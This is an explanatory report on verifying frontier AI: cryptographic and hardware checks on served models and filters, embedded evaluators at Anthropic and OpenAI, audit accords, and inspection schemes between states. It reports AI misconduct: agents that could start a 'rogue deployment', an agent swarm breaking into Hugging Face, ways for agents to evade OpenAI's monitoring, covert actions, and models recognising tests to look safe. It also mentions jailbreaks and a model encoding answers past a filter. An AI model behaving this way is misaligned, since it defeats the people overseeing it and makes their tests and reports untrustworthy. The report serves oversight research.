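*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes giving up some certainty for speed. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along certain paths through the network, which the verifier can check in 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and includes some of the weights, so a verifier who asked for many proofs would gradually collect parts of the model. Because the verifier checks only some paths, it could also miss a small deviation elsewhere in the network.

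Full zero-knowledge proofs can also reveal confidential information. Baker and colleagues note that the systems they reviewed hide a model's weights but not its architecture, which developers often treat as a trade secret. A proof also covers only the computation written into its equations. If the equations describe the model but leave out the filter, the proof will be valid whether or not the filter was on.

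### Testing a model without seeing its weights

All these methods compare the served model with the one the testers examined, so the testers need to know which model they examined. If they send their questions over the internet, the developer would see the questions and could answer them with a specially prepared model. If they ask for a copy of the weights, the developer risks losing its most valuable property.

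*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in protected hardware instead. Confidential computing makes this possible in four steps:

1. The developer and the testers agree on a test program, and both inspect it.
2. The hardware attests that it is running this program. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the testers send the encrypted questions, which only that program can decrypt.
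3. The program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. It does not let the testers read the weights.
4. It releases the score in a signed statement that also contains the hashes of the weights and the questions.

This statement supplies the fingerprint for the register. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the result to a pass or fail, which leaves the testers almost no way to smuggle out information about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. The testers still have to trust the hardware makers.

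A fixed set of questions also leaves no way to follow up a surprising answer. Human testers could design new questions in response, but every intermediate result they see reveals something about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do this work inside the protected environment and have its memory wiped afterwards. They say it is unclear when such systems will be capable and reliable enough.

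A zero-knowledge proof could replace the protected hardware. At zkLLM's speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions on Llama-2-7B would take one GPU about four and a half days, which is reasonable for an occasional evaluation. But the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so it could train the next version to pass.

### Proving that a safeguard is on

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that a particular safeguard was active. The developer puts an open-source safeguard and its settings into a *wrapper*, a program that handles everything going into and out of the AI system, including its use of tools. The protected hardware measures the wrapper and then loads the developer's private system inside it. With each response, the user receives a signed statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash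 of the prompt and response.

The user can check that a response passed through the safeguard without seeing the developer's system. Because that system stays secret, the signature does not show which model produced the response. A regulator that approved a model and a filter together would also need the wrapper to report the hash of the model's weights.

The signature would also be valid if the filter caught nothing. For example, a private model could write a dangerous answer in a code that the filter did not recognise. Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. They can establish that the approved system gave an answer, but not that the answer or the system was safe.

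### A model with a biology filter, after an update

Suppose a regulator approves the example model together with a biology filter, a small program that blocks requests for help making a pathogen. The filter stopped 95% of such requests in the evaluation. A month later, the developer fine-tunes the model to write better code. The developer also loosens the filter because students have complained that it blocks their homework. The filter now stops 60% of requests for help making a pathogen.

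With attested fingerprints, the regulator would immediately see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change mattered. It would notice the loosened filter only if the manifest included the filter's settings.

Everyday questions might reveal the fine-tuning if it changed enough of the answers, but they would never trigger the filter. Dangerous requests would be much better for detecting a loosened filter. If the regulator sent 20 of them and required the filter to stop at least 17, the original filter would fail 1.6% of the time and the loosened one would pass 1.6% of the time. The developer could defeat this test by recognising the regulator's account and applying the original filter to it.

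A zero-knowledge proof would reveal that the weights had changed, because the developer could not prove that answers from the new weights came from the old ones. The proof would miss the filter unless the equations included it. Including it should take little computation compared with proving the model, because the filter is small. The table covers two other situations.

| What happens | Attested fingerprint | Comparison of answers | Zero-knowledge proof |
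|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the weights | Detects the change but not its importance | Detects it if enough answers change | Detects it, since no valid proof is possible |
| The developer loosens the filter | Detects it if the manifest covers the settings | Detects it with about 20 dangerous requests | Detects it if the proof covers the filter |
| The developer turns the filter off for one customer | Detects it only if the regulator sees that customer's signed statements | Misses it if the regulator uses another account | Detects it only if the sample includes that customer and the proof covers the filter |
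| Users discover a way around the unchanged filter | Misses it | Misses it unless the questions use the new trick | Misses it |

It is difficult to detect an unfiltered model served to a single customer, because a customer who wants that model has no reason to report a missing signature. The regulator would need records of all the traffic, since a random sample would probably miss that customer.

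### Which changes should require a new evaluation

A model's fingerprint changes with every update, so a rule requiring a full evaluation for each new fingerprint would be simple to enforce but very expensive and slow. If a developer updated its model every week and an evaluation took three weeks, each update would reach customers only after at least two newer ones were ready. Developers would have a reason to delay updates, including those that fix security problems.

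The amount of computing in an update is a poor guide to its risk. Baker and colleagues mention a hypothetical rule under which developers would retest their models at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance. This is a sensible way to catch growing capabilities, but loosening the filter would not trigger a retest, because it takes no training and leaves the model's benchmark scores unchanged. A short round of fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests might not trigger one either.

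A better rule would base the required checks on what the change could affect. If the developer moves the same model to new machines and its answers vary no more than rounding normally causes, registering the move should be enough. Compression should require a short test, because it alters every weight a little and could weaken refusals without much effect on ordinary answers. After any fine-tuning, loosening of a filter or addition of a tool, the developer should repeat the tests for the risks the change might increase. In the example, the developer would repeat the biology tests and probably the cyberattack tests, since the model now writes better code. A newly trained model would need the full evaluation.

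The regulator would have to rely on the developer's description of an update to decide which tests the update needs, and proofs could make this description more trustworthy. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a developer fine-tuned a model only on data it had committed to and under a stated policy. The method applies to fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove in the faster of two configurations, so an update with 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, while checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. With such a proof, the regulator could be confident that a coding update was trained only on the declared coding data, but it would still need to test what the model had learned from that data.

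Small changes can also add up. If a developer may skip the full evaluation whenever a model's score on the weapons test rises by less than 2 points, ten updates could raise the score by almost 20 points without one. Each update should therefore be compared with the last fully evaluated version, so someone has to keep a copy of that version. The trigger for re-evaluation should also be a change in the served system, even if the developer doesn't call it a new model. *Referential Security* is about services whose behaviour changes while the provider considers the model the same, and tests designed to detect substitution tend to average out this variation.

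Urgent repairs need an exception. If users find a way around the biology filter, the developer should be able to block it the same day and test the new version afterwards, because the approved version is now the more dangerous one. Approval should also expire after a fixed period, even if every fingerprint matches, because people keep finding new ways to misuse an unchanged model.

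## Outside evaluators and auditors inside the developer

Suppose every hardware check in the weapons-test example finds no problem. The regulator then knows that customers get the tested model and that the developer's chips did little other work. The checks don't show whether the developer trained the model on questions much like those in the test, or ran the test five times and reported the best score. They also don't show whether engineers used a version without filters for months before the launch, or whether an agent broke out of its test environment and nobody reported it. To find out, someone has to read the developer's records and question its staff.

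In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing.

### Tests, audits and embedded evaluators

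Outside evaluators need little more than access to a model to test it before release. In 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes ran their first joint test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it tasks in biology, hacking and software development, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. They also found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, could make it answer requests it should have refused. Such results help assess one version of one model, but they reveal little about how the developer trained it or uses it internally.

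Outside testers may not have the version that the developer releases. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, on its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. The center said it still needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the risks of the model OpenAI launched.

In a periodic audit, an outsider examines the developer's argument that its models are safe. METR (2025), for example, reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025. Anthropic's evidence included test scores, the behaviour of models already in use, their similarity to earlier models, and the safeguards around them. An auditor can judge whether such evidence supports the conclusion, but depends heavily on what the developer has chosen to write down.

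An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for a long period with roughly an employee's access. The evaluator can follow a training run as it happens, look for documents the company didn't offer, and ask an engineer why a test was dropped from the schedule.

| | Test before release | Periodic audit | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model | The developer's report and supporting records | Internal systems, training runs and staff |
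| Timing | Shortly before launch | At intervals, often after the models are in use | Continuous |
| Main threat to independence | The developer decides which version to supply | The developer chooses and may pay the auditor | The same, plus months of working alongside the staff |
| What the public gets | Test results | An opinion, perhaps with redactions | Findings over time, perhaps with redactions |

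### Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators the first of three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

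Under the proposal, evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers this step essential for verifying any promise to slow down. The other two steps concern such promises, coordinated between companies and between states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals and called on governments to require those rivals to take it too. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

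In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* writing embedded evaluators into law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. He wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other first steps that it hoped to formalise. He treats a federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, and he would not let companies use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits.

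Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote a safety framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in addition to its own policy. Embedded evaluators can partly address this problem by comparing a report with what they see inside the company, but only if they have the access Amodei described.

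### Who has access, and on what terms

Anthropic has gone furthest in bringing outside evaluators into the company. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

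Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms followed a disagreement, and Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so its work is the closest of any evaluator's to the weapons-test example.

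OpenAI began with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

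In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. The table adds details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
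| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
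| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main task in Amodei's proposal. Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

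OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, to be followed by longer engagements, and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. That is a reasonable way to start, but so far OpenAI has commissioned four specialist studies, and of the two companies only Anthropic has evaluators with employee-like access.

### One risk report and its reviewers

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public test so far of what an outsider can establish. They cover the section on automated research and development, which deals with the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that people can't manage the risks in time.

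In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated answers to such surveys can be. A reviewer can find faults like these mostly by careful reading.

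METR had much more information for the August report, including a private version of it, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

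The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Tests of released models alone could not have shown this, because the estimate draws on models that Anthropic had not released. Staff using the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Either they overestimate the help they get, or other limits keep most of it from speeding up the models' improvement. A reviewer with only the staff's answers could not have noticed the gap between their estimate and METR's.

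Readers of the review cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

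The review also came late for a deployment decision. It appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models. METR could publish its disagreement about the threshold but had no power to hold a model back. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the review and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, so the developer still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

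McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and illustrated why they are useful. Evaluators already inside the company could have raised the same doubt in July.

### The White House accord and state legislation

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, though only these six companies have accepted it.

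Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work. The company then brings in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

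The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, leaving the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. None of the four commitments specifies who pays for the audits.

A bad finding goes to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure someone fixes the problem. The accord does not require the company to delay a launch in the meantime. In the weapons-test example, an auditor could report that the developer had trained its model on the test questions, and the developer could release the model the same week while the board committee arranged a new test. The accord therefore has a requirement and a source of evidence but no firm consequence, though its signatories said it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

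State legislation on audits includes Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that failed would have lost that defence but could still have released its model. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required anyone carrying out an AI audit mandated by state law to enrol with the state, which would have published a register of auditors and taken complaints about misconduct. A register makes it easier to find and exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire good ones.

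### Pay, staffing and secrecy

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria include independence and rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

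METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. METR's *Featured Research* states that it does accept access to models and free use of them, and a developer can withdraw both. A nonprofit that publishes a harsh report may therefore not be invited back, even though it loses no income. A law could fix this by giving approved evaluators a right of access, letting a regulator assign them, and funding them through a levy on all developers. The present arrangements have none of these features, and the developer picks its evaluators and agrees the scope with them.

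Few people can do these evaluations, and METR is now evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

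Sampling solves part of this problem. If a developer has several hundred incident reports and handled 5% of them badly, an evaluator who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mishandled reports. Six people could read that many in a few days. But sampling the reports can't reveal incidents that nobody wrote up. To find those, evaluators need to read informal messages and talk freely to staff, so the missing Slack access at OpenAI matters more than it may seem.

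Specialisation also helps, since SecureBio can review a chapter on biological weapons without understanding the rest of the company. But each evaluator may do a narrow job well while nobody covers the areas outside those jobs, as happened with OpenAI's safety practices under its four agreements.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve because both sides have a good argument. Companies fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, and some findings could help attackers. But companies can also use redactions to hide embarrassing findings. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

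Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI still has a large say over testimony from its own staff. It also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz thinks this could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

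A regulator deciding whether to allow deployment could receive the full report in confidence, as OpenAI received its 61 pages, and publish only its decision. That would protect trade secrets from rivals while giving the evidence to someone outside the company, but it requires a public authority with a right to the report and staff who can understand it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a fully independent evaluator can get a false result if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models took *covert actions*, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They then trained the models to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

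OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from models getting better at noticing evaluations. The score alone cannot settle this. Take a model that still acts covertly 13% of the time when it believes a situation is real, but recognises 97% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate would be

0.13 × (1 − 0.97) ≈ 0.4%,

the same as that of a model that had really improved.

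Evaluators inside the company can look for evidence other than test results. Apollo plans to examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, this directly undermines only the second claim. Apollo can use training records and logs of ordinary work to examine the others. But the quality of those logs depends on the monitoring, and the summer pilot at OpenAI found a trick that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

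Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to audit this kind of risk. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove or disprove. She wants developers to publish their evidence so that researchers can work out proper standards. That is hard to reconcile with redactions as extensive as those in METR's November report.

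Her objection is weaker for the weapons test, because the regulator has set a score in advance and the evaluator mainly has to confirm that the developer ran the test honestly on the right model. No such score exists for loss of control, so an evaluator can offer only an informed opinion, and requiring a pass or a fail would make that opinion look more certain than it is.

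## Verification between rival developers and rival states

Evaluators inside one company can tell a regulator whether that company ran its weapons test honestly, but not what its rivals are doing. If a developer's new model fails the test while a competitor is a month from launching a similar one, a developer that holds back alone loses customers, and the dangerous capability reaches the public a month later anyway. Both companies might hold back if each were sure that the other would too, but neither can inspect the other's data centres, and each knows that the other has a reason to cheat. Governments face the same problem with more at stake. Baker and colleagues expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust other states to do the same.

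### When cheating pays

Take two parties that agree to withhold any model that fails the test. A party that cheats undetected gains G. If the other side catches it, it loses S. The checks catch a cheater with probability p, and keeping the agreement is worth 0. On average a cheater gets

(1 − p) × G − p × S,

which is less than zero when

p > G ÷ (G + S).

If the gain from undetected cheating (G) is 10 and the penalty for being caught (S) is 5, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds two thirds. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to one half. If a government believes that a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage, G might be 100, and with S at 5 the checks would have to catch about 95% of violations. Outsiders cannot measure G, because it depends on what the potential cheater expects to gain.

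In the model, a cheater who gets caught loses the gain. But a finished AI model still works after inspectors discover it. If the cheater keeps G, its average result is G − pS, which in the example is at least 5 even when detection is certain. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be larger than the gain, or someone would have to take the AI model away.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because honest parties may be penalized too. If the checks wrongly accuse an honest party with probability q, the condition becomes p > (G + qS) ÷ (G + S). At q = 0.2, the required chance of detection rises from 67% to 73%.

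The penalty may be smaller in practice than on paper. A court can fine a company, but the usual punishment for a state is that the other side leaves the agreement, which hurts both. The model also covers only the temptation to cheat. A government may instead cheat out of fear that the other side already is, so the checks have to reassure honest parties as well as deter dishonest ones.

A cheater could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal a violation, and note that nuclear inspectors already assume the worst when a state won't cooperate.

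### Time to a secret training run

Inspectors need to find a hidden site before it finishes a training run. At the chip speed given in the background section, 10,000 hidden chips would take about 289 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, which is enough time for nine monthly checks. For a two-thirds chance of finding the site during the run, each check needs only about a 12% chance of success. Larger hidden clusters would leave much less time.

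| Hidden chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Monthly checks before the run ends | Chance of success each check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 19 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 9 | 12% |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 3 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 0 | The run ends before the first check |

These percentages are too low for two reasons. The other side needs time to respond, and if that takes three months, only six checks on the 10,000-chip site come early enough, so each needs a 17% chance of detecting it. Repeated checks are also not independent, because a building that looked like a warehouse in a January satellite image will probably look like one in February.

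Better algorithms shorten the warning time further. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a cheater who starts a year later would need 96 days on the same 10,000 chips. A cheater could also split the run among several small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres.

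There is no such warning time for a model that someone has already trained or stolen. It can start running on 32 chips the same day, and any detection will come after it has been used. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model. They find it promising to secure the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely.

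### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. It has to confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that those models have the required properties, such as a low score on the weapons test. It also has to account for all the work of known data centres and make sure that nobody has hidden ones. They propose six *layers*, or separate sources of evidence, three using technology and three using people.

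| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Attached devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
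| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did, and trusted machines re-run samples of it | Someone has to make and install the sensors and build the trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, confidential channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without giving themselves away |
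| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of their six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. They propose six because a trick that defeats one may fail against another. An operator who forges the records of a secret run still has to explain the electricity it used and keep every engineer on the project quiet.

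Suppose each of the six layers has a 40% chance of catching a violation. One layer alone falls well short of the two thirds in the example, but two independent layers reach 64%, three reach 78% and all six reach 95%. If a single flaw, such as a backdoor in the chips that re-run the samples, defeats all three technical layers, the chance of detection falls back to 78%. If the government also intimidates witnesses and coaches the people whom inspectors interview, only the intelligence layer is left, and the chance falls to 40%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is plausible for a company but less so for a state that controls its chip suppliers, its police and its laboratories.

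An intelligence agency that learns of a violation from an informant may also be unable to prove it without exposing the informant. Other states may then struggle to tell its accusation from one made by a government that only wants a way out of the agreement.

Each side also has to protect its secrets, since an inspection that revealed model weights or training methods would help the rival more than cheating would. Baker and colleagues therefore exempt smaller projects, and propose that the prover submit its declarations through technology that lets the verifier test them without reading them. Both sides would examine the taps and sensors beforehand and restrict what the devices can record. Whistleblowers would report only to the programme. Where a mechanism can also shut chips down, several parties would have to approve its use. Lie detectors might make interviews more effective, but Baker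 and colleagues warn that they would be open to abuse.

The human layers could be ready first because countries have run whistleblower programmes and interviewed weapons scientists before, and these layers can provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on many problems. How long that takes will depend on funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the designs. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and draws partly on 18 interviews with experts.

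### Physical access as a substitute

Scher and Thiergart organise their study around three tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. They assume that governments run or closely direct the main AI projects and badly want an agreement to work. In that case, inspectors could start almost at once by counting chips and installing cameras in data centres, because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

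Scher and Thiergart are therefore more hopeful than Baker and colleagues about an agreement made at short notice, and less concerned with keeping inspectors at a distance. Both studies conclude that most of the technical methods aren't ready, and Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority need years of research. But they think engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG, the programmable guard beside the AI chip, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. On that estimate, an agreement signed early in 2027 would depend on inspectors, cameras and informants until at least 2029.

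Scher and Thiergart also consider having developers train AI systems to refuse tasks that violate an international agreement, which could help with verification if AI does much of a laboratory's intellectual work. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A state that wanted to cheat could also train a version that did not refuse, so the verifier would still have to check which model was running.

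### Equipment that both sides can trust

If the United States supplied all the monitoring devices for a Chinese data centre, China would suspect that they were being used for spying, while the United States would suspect that Chinese-supplied devices were rigged to report whatever China wanted. A joint procedure could satisfy both countries by letting China, the country being inspected, control what information leaves the building and letting the United States, the verifier, control how the devices reach their results.

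1. The two sides agree on an open design, and the engineers of each look for flaws.
2. A factory builds more devices than the inspectors need. Each side picks some at random, takes them home and pulls them apart.
3. The sides install the rest together, with seals, cameras or guards from both.
4. The device releases only an agreed result, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent". The prover keeps the memory, or both sides destroy it.

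Researchers on nuclear disarmament have proposed similar procedures for instruments that inspect warheads. Random selection is more likely to catch a bad device when there are more of them. If 10 devices out of 100 contain a backdoor, a side that dismantles 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 20%. The design should therefore ensure that no single device can ruin the whole inspection.

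Dismantling a device helps only if an engineer can recognise a backdoor. According to Baker and colleagues, scanning a finished chip to check that its circuits match the published design is an open problem. This check should be easier for a power meter than for a modern AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, so simple sensors are a better place to start.

The machines that re-run samples of declared work are harder to handle this way, because they need powerful AI chips, which few companies make. Each side could re-run the samples on chips from its own suppliers and compare results, but different chips round numbers differently, which would make the results harder to compare. Baker and colleagues instead suggest clusters that both sides can physically guard. These could be small because they would re-run only samples.

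For some tasks the two sides can do without a shared processor altogether, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

### Agreements between developers

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the research organisation GovAI, proposed *coordinated pausing*. In the weapons-test example, a developer whose model failed the test would stop the related research and inform the other developers, who would stop their own related work too. The developers would then study the dangerous capability, add safeguards, and start again only when those safeguards met an agreed standard.

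Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily and public pressure keeps them to it. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause.

In the voluntary version, each developer reports its own failures. Reporting one stops its most valuable work, so the developer has a reason to choose easy tests. A common auditor would remove much of that temptation by asking every developer the same questions, but someone would still have to check that the other developers had paused. An auditor might notice a large training run that continued, but might miss "related research" done by a few engineers on a small cluster.

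Competition law is another obstacle. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. If the largest AI developers agree to keep their best products off the market, they are limiting what customers can buy, and good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might treat a short, narrow pause more leniently if it came after a model failed a weapons test, but developers' lawyers would not want to risk a lawsuit. Exchanging launch dates and unpublished test results could also create legal risk, even without a pause.

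A company can still pause on its own, and a law could order all developers to pause without any agreement among them. Developers who favour a slowdown therefore have a reason to ask for legislation. Amodei moved towards legislation, from coordination between companies in his September essay to legal limits on the speed of development in November.

In July 2026, two months before the first essay, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had made a similar request in an open letter about AI systems that do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify when to use them to slow development.

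A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examines the reasoning behind the letter. IFP finds evidence that companies are increasingly automating their research, but is less sure that this has made models improve faster. As of August, independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. METR's November estimate, which used unreleased models, has since given stronger grounds for concern, at least about Anthropic. IFP also points out that the letter gives no detailed justification for its claims, and that "pacing" could describe many policies.

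### The US–China dialogue

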